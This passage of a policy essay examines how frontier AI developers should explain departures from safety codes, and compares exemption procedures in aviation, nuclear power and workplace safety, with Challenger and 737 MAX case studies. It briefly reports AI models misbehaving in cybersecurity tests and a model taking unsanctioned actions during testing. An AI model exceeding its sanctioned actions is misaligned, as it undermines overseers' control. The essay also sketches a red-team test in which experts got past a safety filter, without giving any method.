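No developer appears to have published a gap analysis. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study by outsiders, does something similar. It matches each safety and security measure in a draft of the code with passages from companies' public documents, so readers can look for measures that a company has not addressed. But a passage from a company's policy does not prove that its staff followed the policy, or that a substitute for a measure works.

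Martino Lena notes that the code requires signatories to justify some decisions, such as how much risk they accept, but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Under her proposal, the AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make value judgements, and each developer would record what it decided at each point and on what principle. The office could then see which companies were consistent outliers. This would help most with omissions, because a blank entry on a standard list is easier to notice than a gap in free-form text. The records would not show which choices were safe enough, and she thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed standards while the technology moves so fast.

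Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to safety cases, because Anthropic has to argue in them that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models draws on the report from August. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, which shows that it did not publish only favourable evidence. It also judged, with "some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Acknowledging uncertainty is better than not doing so, but a reader also needs to know how much uncertainty there is and what result would change the company's mind.

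Anthropic's policy sometimes requires an outside review of a Risk Report, including the parts the company has redacted. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. These reviewers may well have the expertise to find a bad argument, but they can only publish their criticism, and Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

### Two real cases

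Anthropic's October 2024 account of its four shortfalls is a rare published explanation of departures from a safety framework. The grades below reflect the size of each departure.

| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What is missing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tests three days late | Staff used the time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities | Very little | Good |
| Changed an autonomy test without updating the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new test was a stronger measure of the same ability | Evidence that it was stronger | Fair |
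| Left out basic techniques for drawing out abilities | An internal report had disclosed the gaps, the risk of badly underestimating the model was low, and staff now track such gaps | Which tests, why staff left the techniques out, and whether they would repeat the tests | Poor |
| Did not design tests to show the required safety margin | Nobody could predict the margin confidently, so staff used observations and rough predictions, though better ones might become necessary | The risk domain and the observations | Fair |

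The third explanation is the weakest because it is partly circular. The missing techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, might have shown that it was more capable than Anthropic thought. Anthropic couldn't rule this out by citing tests that didn't use those techniques. The company also did not explain how any of the four departures came about. If it had answered the Commission's question from 2014, readers would know which departures were deliberate and which were mistakes.

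In September 2026 Anthropic gave far less explanation for skipping an outside test. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test the model before launch, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute had recently reported that the previous model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions during a test. Anthropic had not confirmed a reason when IT Pro published its article.

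*Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, adds that only vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point, and that Anthropic gave no date for extending access. This describes the company's customer policy but does not explain why it should apply to a government safety tester. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies were expected to keep new models from the institute.

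The institute's tests are voluntary, so Anthropic may not have broken any rule, and the American testers may have tested the model just as well. METR, for example, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. But what the public was told fails as an explanation on almost every count. The public had no confirmed reason for the departure, no account of who had replaced the institute on biology and cybersecurity, and no date for the institute's return. A few days later, as Martino Lena notes, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. That may prove a better safeguard than the institute's tests, but the public had to take this on trust.

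### One skipped test, explained twice

Suppose a code requires developers to give independent evaluators the kind of access described in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code. Evaluators get the most capable versions of a model, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer". The developer whose evaluator has a month's backlog cannot use that exception, because its new model is much more capable than the last. It could write this:

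| Empty explanation | Mark |
|---|---|
| "We take biological risk extremely seriously." | Worthless. Any developer could write this about any model. |
| "External testing was not completed before launch owing to scheduling constraints." | Admits a departure but does not name the rule. The passive hides who decided, and the constraint could be the evaluator's calendar or the company's own launch date. |
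| "Our extensive internal testing raised no significant concerns." | Mentions a substitute, but not what staff tested, what they found or what would have counted as significant. The rule exists because staff are not independent. |
| "We are confident that the model is safe to release." | Asserts the conclusion and admits no uncertainty. |
| "We will continue to engage outside experts as appropriate." | Sets no date or condition, so the company can never break this promise. |

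An adequate explanation would take more work, and so would the release it describes:

| Adequate explanation | Mark |
|---|---|
| "On 3 March we plan to release Model B to 40 companies before its outside biology test, which rule 7 of the code requires us to finish first." | Names the rule, the model and the date while readers can still object. |
| "Our evaluator cannot start until 1 April, and the two others we asked were also full. A rival has launched, and we do not want to wait." | Gives facts that the evaluators can confirm. The rival's launch makes nothing safer, but readers should know about the pressure. |
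| "Until the test is over, we will exclude life-science companies, and a filter will block detailed questions about making or spreading pathogens." | Offers a substitute aimed at the same danger. It restricts the untested abilities instead of measuring them. |
| "Two virologists whom the regulator chose spent eight days attacking the filter. They got through in 3 of 400 attempts. We have closed those gaps and given the regulator all 400 transcripts." | Reports the failures and lets the regulator check for selective evidence. To show that the risk is very low, the company would need many more attempts. |
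| "We do not know how much more Model B knows about pathogens than our last model. If it knows much more, each failure of the filter could do more harm." | States the main uncertainty, which the missing test would have reduced. |
| "We will cut off access if anyone else gets past the filter, if the evaluator has not started by 8 April, or if the test shows that the model crosses our danger threshold." | Ends the departure on a fixed date or on specific bad news. |
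| "Our head of safety opposed a full public release. The board's safety committee approved this smaller one on 18 February." | Shows who decided, and that someone disagreed. |
| "The regulator has our full safety case, and we will not release the model if it objects by 2 March." | Gives a competent reader the power to refuse, which an ordinary comply-or-explain code would not. |

The regulator might still refuse because three failures in 400 are too many for a model of unknown ability, or ask the virologists to attack the repaired filter again. The explanation is adequate because it gives the regulator enough information to decide. It is a little over 200 words, which is too long by Shrives and Brennan's standard, but they were grading explanations about company boards.

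### What developers can keep secret

The developer should not publish how the virologists got past the filter, because the same tricks might work on another company's model even after the developer has closed those gaps. Lists of blocked topics and details of which steps in making a weapon the model gets right could also help an attacker. Rivals could exploit other details, such as training methods or a launch date. But companies also withhold information only to protect themselves. At the FRC's meetings in December 2011, some worried about lawsuits, the press and campaign groups.

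With redaction, the developer publishes the explanation but removes the sensitive parts. California's SB 53 allows this to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The public can still follow the outline of the argument, but can't tell whether a missing paragraph contains a dangerous fact or a weak argument. It helps if the developer labels each gap, for example as "method of defeating a filter".

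A developer can file its explanation confidentially, so that the regulator sees all of it but the public may see none. The European Commission promises to protect trade secrets and public safety when handling the information it collects. Confidentiality lets a developer be much franker about what its tests missed. But outsiders cannot correct mistakes or tell whether officials treat companies alike, which is also true of the American pre-release review. The regulator could partly address this by publishing which rule the developer departed from, how long the departure lasts and what the regulator decided.

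An outside reviewer can read the full text of an explanation and tell the public whether the redactions are justified and whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. The public still cannot check this independent opinion, so how far they can trust it depends largely on who chose the reviewer, who pays and which questions the reviewer was free to ask.

These methods work best together. The developer can publish a short explanation like the one above and file the full safety case with the regulator, while a reviewer reports on what the public cannot see. Secrecy should also end when the reason for it does. A launch date stops being secret at launch, but a method of defeating filters may stay dangerous for years. The regulator could require the developer to publish each redacted passage after six months unless the developer can show that publication would still do harm.

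## How do aviation, nuclear power and workplace safety grant exemptions?

In the United States, a firm that wants an exemption from an aviation, nuclear or workplace safety rule must justify it and get the regulator's approval before departing from the rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally want the firm's alternative to be as safe as following the rule, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can accept some extra risk if it is not "undue". In Britain, a firm can depart from an approved code of practice on workplace safety without permission, but it may later have to prove in a criminal court that it obeyed the law in another way.

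### Aviation: equal safety, argued in public

Anyone who wants relief from an FAA regulation files a petition on a public docket. Under Part 11 of the agency's regulations, which appears in the government's online code as eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures*, the petition must:

- name the regulation, the extent of the relief and the reason for it;
- explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole;
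- explain why it would not adversely affect safety, or how it would provide a level of safety at least equal to the rule's;
- include a summary that the FAA can publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The petitioner should file 120 days before it needs the exemption. The FAA usually publishes a summary of the petition and allows 20 days for comments. It can skip publication and comment for good cause, after considering factors such as whether the exemption would set a precedent and whether delay would hurt the petitioner. It puts its decision in the docket. If the FAA denies the petition, the petitioner has 60 days to ask for reconsideration and must show a significant new fact, an important factual error or a misreading of the law.

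The statute behind these exemptions requires the FAA only to find that they are in the public interest. The requirement to show safety comes from the agency's own regulations and does not apply to every exemption. Congress lets the FAA exempt small airports from rules on firefighting equipment on the grounds that compliance would be unreasonably costly, burdensome or impractical. Federal regulations limit this relief to airports that board less than 0.25% of the country's airline passengers.

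The FAA can also add safety requirements when an aircraft is so unusual that the existing rules do not cover its dangers. It does this by issuing a "special condition", which applies to that design alone, and it normally invites public comment. A regulator of frontier AI would probably need this power at least as often as the power to exempt, because a new model may have abilities that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

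### Nuclear power: no undue risk

An NRC exemption has to pass two tests, which eCFR's *Specific exemptions* sets out in section 50.12 of the commission's regulations. The exemption must be lawful, present no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national defence and security. There must also be "special circumstances", which exist if any of the following is true:

1. The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
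2. Applying the rule in this case would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
3. Compliance would cause undue hardship, or would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule or than similar firms have to pay.
4. The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any decrease in safety.
5. The relief is only temporary, and the applicant has made good-faith efforts to comply.
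6. The NRC did not consider some other important circumstance when it adopted the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

If an applicant relies solely on the last of these, the NRC's most senior staff official must consult the commissioners before granting the exemption.

The NRC has often exempted owners of permanently closed reactors from planning for emergencies beyond the site, because the requirement no longer serves its purpose. The commission wrote its emergency planning rules for operating reactors. After the fuel at a closed plant has cooled enough, an accident can no longer spread radiation as far or as fast.

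This standard is looser than the FAA's. It openly allows some loss of safety and lets an applicant cite its costs. But however high the costs, the applicant must persuade the NRC that the risk is not undue. Section 50.12 does not define "undue", so the outcome depends heavily on the commission's expertise. The AI developer whose outside evaluator had a month's backlog would have a fair claim to temporary relief if it had tried other evaluators. It would have much more trouble showing that an early release posed no undue risk, because the missing test was supposed to help show that.

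The NRC has kept the same approach for newer technology. Its Part 53 regulations, written mainly for advanced reactors, repeat both the undue-risk test and the requirement for special circumstances (*Specific exemptions*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations).

### Workplaces: a different method, equally safe

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, grants exemptions called variances. Under section 6(d) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer can get a permanent variance if it proves that its own methods make the workplace at least as safe and healthful as the standard would. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

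OSHA stresses that a variance is not an exemption, except in cases involving national defence. An employer must offer alternative protection to get a variance, so a permanent variance is an alternative means of compliance.

OSHA typically takes about a year to grant a variance. It publishes the application, collects and analyses comments, and then publishes its decision in a second notice. The employer can request an interim order that lets it use its proposed method while it waits. It must post a notice where its workers will see it and tell them that they can ask for a hearing. Airline passengers get no personal notice of an FAA petition, nor would the people an AI model might endanger get one if its developer sought an exemption.

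OSHA often rejects applications for procedural reasons, usually within six weeks. Some employers apply to escape a citation they are already contesting. In 2015 a company asked for an exemption from the Act's general duty to protect workers from serious recognised hazards, and OSHA replied that it grants no variances from that duty. OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* also includes a 2016 request from drilling contractors to use different ladder safety devices on derricks, which the agency denied because they no longer needed a variance. Counting denials would therefore make OSHA look stricter than it is.

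A temporary variance gives a firm more time to comply, but unlike under the NRC's rules, employers can't use cost as a reason for one. Firms that want to test a new safety technique need an experimental variance before they start. According to OSHA's *How to Apply for a Variance*, the agency will generally assess the site to verify that the proposed conditions are safe.

A variance covers only the employer and workplaces it names, and the employer cannot transfer it. OSHA later inspects to see whether the method still works and whether the employer is meeting the conditions. An employer that breaks the conditions must return to the original standard.

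### Britain's approved codes of practice

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives employers broad duties, such as protecting their workers' health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, can approve codes of practice with practical advice on meeting these duties. A building owner does not have to ask the HSE before using a method that differs from the code's to control legionella bacteria in its water system.

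The code has its main legal effect if the firm is prosecuted. Under section 17 of the Act, failing to follow an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors accuse the firm of breaching a duty and prove that it did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court will find against it on that point unless satisfied that the firm complied with the duty in some other way.

A firm that follows the code has much less to prove, so most will follow it unless they are confident they can defend a different method. Developers that have not signed the EU's AI code are in a similar position, except that the European Commission judges their alternative.

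The obvious weakness is that a prosecution often follows an injury, when the firm's explanation comes too late to protect the person who was hurt. If the HSE finds out about the danger earlier, its inspectors can order the firm to fix a breach or to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury. But a firm that departs from a code does not have to tell the HSE, so an inspector may have no reason to visit.

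### The procedures compared

| | FAA exemption | NRC exemption | OSHA permanent variance | British approved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The FAA | The NRC | OSHA | The firm at first; inspectors and courts later |
| What is the safety test? | No adverse effect on safety, or equal safety | No undue risk, plus a special circumstance | At least as safe and healthful as the standard | The firm met its underlying legal duty |
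| Who bears the burden of proof? | The petitioner | The applicant, unless the NRC acts on its own initiative | The employer | The firm, once prosecutors prove that it departed from the code |
| Who hears about it? | The public, usually with 20 days to comment | Section 50.12 requires no notice, though the NRC commonly publishes its decisions | The public, through two notices, and the workers | Often nobody, unless an inspector visits or the case reaches court |
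| When does it expire? | Usually on a stated date, though the holder can ask for an extension | Section 50.12 sets no fixed term | On the date in the published notice, if there is one | There is no permission to expire |
| Can the regulator end it early? | The FAA can amend or rescind it | The NRC can order changes to a reactor's licence | The labour secretary can revoke it after six months | An inspector can order the firm to change or stop |

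Regulators publish individual decisions more readily than totals. The FAA has a searchable database of exemptions it has issued, but readers can't tell from it what share of petitions fail.

### How common and how visible exemptions are

Coglianese et al. made the best count across American agencies by searching the Federal Register for notices that agencies had labelled as waivers or exemptions. They found an average of 567 a year between 1979 and 2016, about one for every six final rules. The true number is certainly higher, because agencies seldom have to publish such decisions in the Register.

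To find out how much the public can learn about regulatory relief, one study randomly sampled provisions that let agencies grant it to businesses, 75 from federal statutes and 75 from regulations.

| | Statutes | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| The text requires or recommends some disclosure | 15% | 20% |
| Any information is available online | 39% | 47% |
| The agency lists who received relief | 20% | 16% |

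The FAA and OSHA are therefore unusually open. Coglianese et al. argue that other agencies are more secretive because they face little pressure to publish exemptions. An agency has to publish a rule before it can enforce it, but an exemption works just as well if only the recipient knows about it. The recipient has no reason to complain, and each member of the public may lose too little to hire a lawyer. Those who do sue must show that the exemption injured them in particular, which is hard if it slightly raises a risk for everyone.

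The Environmental Protection Agency could exempt small refineries from a renewable fuel obligation if they would otherwise suffer disproportionate hardship. In 2018 journalists revealed that it had exempted a large refinery belonging to the billionaire Carl Icahn, a former adviser to President Trump. Competitors and the public learned of the exemption only through a leak.

Secret or routine exemptions can also weaken safety, though the evidence is often less clear than the examples suggest. Coglianese et al. note that 70% of recalls of high-risk medical devices between 2005 and 2009 involved products that had gone through a fast-track review. That figure means little without knowing what share of all high-risk devices went through that review.

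They also write that exemptions appear to have contributed to the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 people in 2010. Officials had routinely exempted deepwater operators from some requirements, mostly on testing blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. They had approved exemptions days before the accident. But the national commission that investigated it mainly blamed a failed cement seal and a pressure test that the crew misread, so the exemptions were at most one cause among several.

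### Challenger: seven launches under a waived constraint

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Departures from a safety rule were much closer to the cause of this accident. The presidential commission under William Rogers found that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, the second as a backup for the first.

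NASA had known for years that the backup O-ring in the shuttle's booster joints might not work. In December 1982 it reclassified the joints as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and in March 1983 it waived its requirement for a reliable backup so that flights could continue. Engineers later examined a booster from an April 1985 flight and found that, in the joint near the nozzle, the first O-ring had failed completely and the second had started to erode.

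Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded in July with a launch constraint, which in principle meant that the shuttle should not fly until NASA had dealt with the problem. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and again for Challenger. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for approving the launch had not known about the constraint or the six earlier waivers.

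The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because the cold could stiffen the O-rings. They wanted a temperature of at least 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown, but the forecast was far colder. After Mulloy and others at NASA challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe.

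NASA had a procedure that appeared rigorous. Before every flight, someone had to consider the problem and formally waive the constraint. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that the managers had largely followed the agency's rules. She called what happened the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a warning sign because nothing terrible has happened yet.

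The procedure failed for several reasons that a regulator could address:

- The manager who imposed the constraint could also waive it, and he was responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule.
- Nobody told the senior officials who might have objected.
- NASA treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe, although the damage showed that the joint was not working as designed.
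- On the last night, the burden of proof moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait.

Each waiver also covered only a single flight, but an expiry date is a weak safeguard if renewal is almost automatic. Requiring new evidence for each waiver, such as a test of the O-rings at the forecast temperature, would have helped more. NASA was both operator and regulator here, as an AI developer is when it grants itself an exception to its own safety framework.

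### The 737 MAX: a petition that failed

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Coglianese et al. mention the aircraft as a case of a company bypassing a regulatory obligation, because Boeing had it certified as a change to an existing design. Approval of such a change typically takes three to five years, and approval of a new type takes five to nine. However, this was a standard route to certification rather than an exemption. Investigators traced the crashes largely to flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had not needed an exemption for that software, and it had told the FAA and pilots too little about it.

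Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with a 2020 law that barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after two years unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two later versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, missed the deadline. The FAA couldn't waive a deadline set by statute, so Boeing had to persuade Congress to change it. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for both versions, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX family.

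Boeing's best-known petition to the FAA concerned the MAX 7's engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet if pilots left it on in dry air. In August 2023 the FAA told crews of MAX aircraft already in service to limit the system's use in some conditions, to avoid damage that "could result in loss of control of the ..." (quoted in Associated Press, 2024). Boeing had no permanent fix ready for the MAX 7, which was still awaiting certification, so late that year it asked for a temporary exemption from the relevant design standards. The Air Current's *Boeing withdraws exemption request for 737 Max 7 inlet de-icing system* reports that Boeing wanted the exemption to last until May 2026.

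On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident drew attention to Boeing's petition, although it involved neither the anti-ice system nor any exemption. In a letter to the FAA on 24 January, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024) strongly opposed the request, warning that the engine's housing could break apart and that debris could pierce the cabin and endanger passengers in window seats behind the wing. Boeing withdrew the petition five days later. In a statement published by FlightGlobal, the company said it was confident that the exemption would have been safe, but would complete an engineering solution during certification instead.

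The procedure gave critics time to object, because Boeing had to describe the hazard and ask for permission before the MAX 7 carried any paying passengers. If Boeing had only had to explain its departure from the rule in documents published with the finished aircraft, Duckworth would have been objecting to a plane already in service.

However, the FAA never had to decide whether relying on pilots to switch the system off was as safe as a compliant design, because Boeing withdrew its request under political pressure. That pressure might not have been enough without the Alaska Airlines accident. The withdrawal did not affect aircraft already in service. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for a pilots' union, told reporters that hundreds of them had the same problem and were "dependent on pilot memory to avoid a failure" (The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*).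 The FAA was letting those aircraft fly with much the same safeguard that critics rejected for the MAX 7.

This difference in treatment has a practical basis, since grounding hundreds of airliners costs far more than delaying a new model. It also means that a regulator needs, in addition to exemption procedures, a separate power to restrict products when someone discovers a hazard after their release.

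### What frontier AI lacks

A new AI regulator could copy most of these procedures almost immediately. It could open a docket, set a comment period, attach conditions and require a fresh case for each renewal. Deciding whether a developer's alternative was as safe as following the rule would be much harder.

Aviation regulators can draw on a long record of flights, failures and accidents. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", usually taken to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. Engineers cannot observe a new design for a billion hours, but they can combine tests with data on how often similar parts have failed. Nuclear engineers make comparable estimates for pumps, valves and generators. AI developers have only a few years of incidents, many involving models they have since replaced, and no agreed way to use these incidents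 to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

The established industries also have tests whose results companies and regulators will usually accept. Boeing and the FAA could argue about whether pilots would remember to switch off the anti-ice system, but they could measure how hot the inlet became. OpenAI, by contrast, had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a developer and a regulator can't agree on how dangerous a model is, they will struggle to agree that two ways of controlling it are equally safe.

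Finally, someone has to examine the applicant's case and check what happens afterwards. The NRC stations inspectors at operating reactors, and OSHA's inspectors return to workplaces with variances. The EU's AI Office is only beginning to gain experience with this kind of work. Hiring experts from the industry would help it catch up, but an experienced regulator can still rely too heavily on the companies it oversees. The FAA had decades of experience when it certified the first 737 MAX, yet it left much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

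## Do exemptions weaken a standard or allow a stricter one?

Exemptions allow a stricter standard if an exempt developer must provide a substitute that works nearly as well and the regulator checks that it does. They weaken the standard if developers can use them to do nothing. Regulators could also learn from exemptions which rules need changing, but most of the exemptions and exclusions in current AI law produce little evidence for this.

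### The case for exemptions

The argument that exemptions allow a stricter standard has four premises:

1. If nobody can escape a rule, lawmakers must set it at a level that even the developer with the most difficult case can meet.
2. Difficult cases are rare, and a strict rule would cost those developers far more than it costs the rest.
3. Those developers can achieve most of the same safety in another way.
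4. The regulator can tell which cases are difficult.

If all four are true, lawmakers can write a demanding rule for ordinary developers and leave the difficult cases to the exemption procedure.

Lawmakers sometimes pass a strict rule with no relief for difficult cases, so "must" in the first premise is too strong. But they may relent later, as Congress did when it lifted the 737 MAX deadline, in effect granting the exemption itself.

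How often difficult cases arise depends on the rule. Requiring an outside test before every release is a small burden for a developer that releases two models a year, but a large one for a developer that updates its model every week. A rule about protecting model weights from theft probably burdens similar companies about equally, so exemptions from it would be harder to justify.

Supporters also argue that exemptions let developers try new safety methods. Schuett and colleagues' example of a specific rule is a requirement to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Developers had relied on this method to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might be more effective. If the law had required the older method, a developer would have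 needed an exemption to replace it.

But the developer could have used both methods. It can run a new biology test alongside the required one and let the regulator compare the results. It can also switch off a filter for its testers while keeping it on for the public. A developer needs an exemption only if using both methods is too expensive or one interferes with the other, so experimentation justifies fewer exemptions than it first seems to.

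Strict rules can encourage new methods. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation. Much of the research concerns environmental rules, and one review found that these generally had small effects on competitiveness and led to some new clean technology. The results may not carry over to AI, but a developer that faces a high cost has a reason to look for a cheaper method that works. Waiving the duty removes that reason unless the regulator requires a substitute.

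### The case against them

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. A developer knows more than the regulator about its own costs and models, so it can make a weak case look like a strong one.
2. If officials can grant relief, companies will spend money on persuading them.
3. Each exemption makes the next one harder to refuse, because applicants will demand the same treatment as their rivals.

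If these are true, exemptions will spread until the strict rule applies mainly to developers with bad lawyers.

Weak cases for exemption are especially hard to detect in AI. If OpenAI had asked for an exemption on the grounds that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, the regulator would have had no definitive way to check the claim.

Lobbying is a real danger, but lawmakers cannot avoid it by leaving exemptions out of a rule. Early drafts of the June 2026 executive order on reviewing AI models would have given the government access to models for 90 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry members and advisers to President Trump, including the investor David Sacks, lobbied against the draft language. The final order allows up to 30 days. That limit was at least public and applied to every developer, whereas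 an exemption may benefit one company and stay hidden.

The order also allows the kind of discretion that critics of exemptions worry about. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get a model early. A company that wants early access has a strong incentive to lobby for it.

Exemptions can be useful precedents if a run of similar ones leads the regulator to amend the rule. They weaken the standard when officials keep granting them because they did so last time, and nobody asks whether the rule or the exemptions are wrong.

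### Ten developers

Suppose each of ten developers could prevent 10 units of harm by following a strict rule. Compliance would cost eight of them 4 units each, but the other two build their models differently and would have to spend 30 each. Those two could each use an alternative method that prevents 9 units of harm and costs 5. Lawmakers could instead pass a lax rule that prevents 4 units of harm per developer and costs each developer 1.

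| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost to developers | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax rule for everyone | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Strict rule without exemptions | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Strict rule with the two correct exemptions | 98 | 42 | 56 |
| Strict rule with those two and five unwarranted exemptions | 48 | 22 | 26 |

Without exemptions, the strict rule does worse than the lax one because two developers bear 60 of the 92 units of cost. With the correct exemptions, it does almost twice as well as the lax one. But an ordinary developer that gets an exemption and does nothing saves 4 units of cost and allows 10 units of harm, a net loss of 6. Four such mistakes reduce the strict rule's total to 32, and a fifth reduces it to 26, which is less than the lax rule's total.

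Refusing an exemption to a developer that deserves one does as much harm as granting four unwarranted exemptions, because the developer then produces a net loss of 20 instead of a gain of 4. If the regulator refused every applicant to be safe, the total would return to 8.

These totals count a developer's costs as heavily as the public's safety. Someone who cares only about preventing harm would prefer the strict rule without exemptions. They would also prefer the strict rule with five unwarranted exemptions to the lax rule, because it prevents 48 units of harm rather than 40. With a sixth unwarranted exemption, they would prefer the lax rule.

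The example also assumes that the two developers with high costs would follow the strict rule however much it cost them. If they withdrew their models instead, the total would be 48, minus whatever the public lost by not having those models. If that loss were small, even correct exemptions would add little, and two unwarranted exemptions would cancel the gain.

The regulator can prevent most unwarranted exemptions without knowing anyone's costs. If it makes every exempt developer use the alternative method, an ordinary developer would pay 5 units instead of 4 and have no reason to apply. Developers will falsely claim hardship only if they expect to get away with doing less. The regulator should therefore spend more effort on checking what exempt developers do instead than on investigating their claims of hardship. If the alternative were cheaper for everyone, all ten developers would apply,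 and the regulator would learn that it had probably required the wrong method.

The regulator could also require exempt developers to follow at least the lax rule. Then, even if all eight ordinary developers got unwarranted exemptions, the total would be 32, slightly better than under the lax rule alone.

Under comply or explain, developers in effect exempt themselves. An ordinary developer saves 4 units by doing nothing, so it will follow the code only if giving a bad explanation would make it lose more than that through lost customers, staff or reputation. If no reader objects to bad explanations, all ten developers save money by doing nothing, and the total is zero.

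### When a weak rule is worse than none

The lax rule in this example does some good, but a weak rule can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Either company can make the product safer. They agree beforehand how to split the revenue, and the regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both.

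In the simplest version, safety is the only thing customers pay for. Call the safety of the general developer's model *g* and the safety of the finished product *s*. If the companies split the revenue equally and all the model's other parameters are 1, their profits are:

- general developer: *s*/2 − *g*²
- specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

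Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to reach a safety level of 0.4. The general developer can add no safety itself, because the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone and will still make a small profit. The general developer's profit rises to 0.2, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak minimum for the specialist has this effect whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

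A stronger rule for both companies can benefit everyone. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. They could not have relied on a private promise to do this, because once the general developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by stopping early.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which customers pay for performance as well as safety, and found both effects again. But some of their assumptions favour safety. In the game, customers pay more for a safer product, companies never break the rules, and harm to outsiders does not affect anyone's profits. These assumptions are a poor fit for a model that helps a terrorist build a weapon.

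The model also has no exemptions, so it can't show whether they are a good idea. But it suggests that lawmakers should consider how excluding one company changes the behaviour of others. If a law excluded frontier developers and imposed a weak duty on the companies that adapt their models, the developers might leave safety work to those companies. California and the EU have avoided this mistake by putting the main duties on the developers of the most capable models.

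### Principles first, rules later

A regulator that knows little about AI will struggle to judge substitutes for a required method. Schuett and colleagues propose starting with principles and adding specific rules later, which would make exemptions matter less at first. If the law requires only that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level, a developer can use an unusual method without an exemption, as long as it persuades the regulator that the method achieves this.

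This avoids making two developers spend 30 units each on an unsuitable method, but the regulator has to judge the methods of all ten developers instead of two. Schuett and colleagues therefore want close supervision. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, and independent evaluators would test models and check whether companies had followed their policies.

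Besides immature safety practices and regulators that are better at judging than at prescribing, the proposal assumes that:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly;
- developers are in the best position to invent better safety practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

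On these assumptions, somebody has to check developers' claims because their interests differ from the public's, but the officials who would do so lack expertise. Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that expertise urgently. If a government adopts the principles before it hires the experts, developers will in the meantime get something close to an exemption on request.

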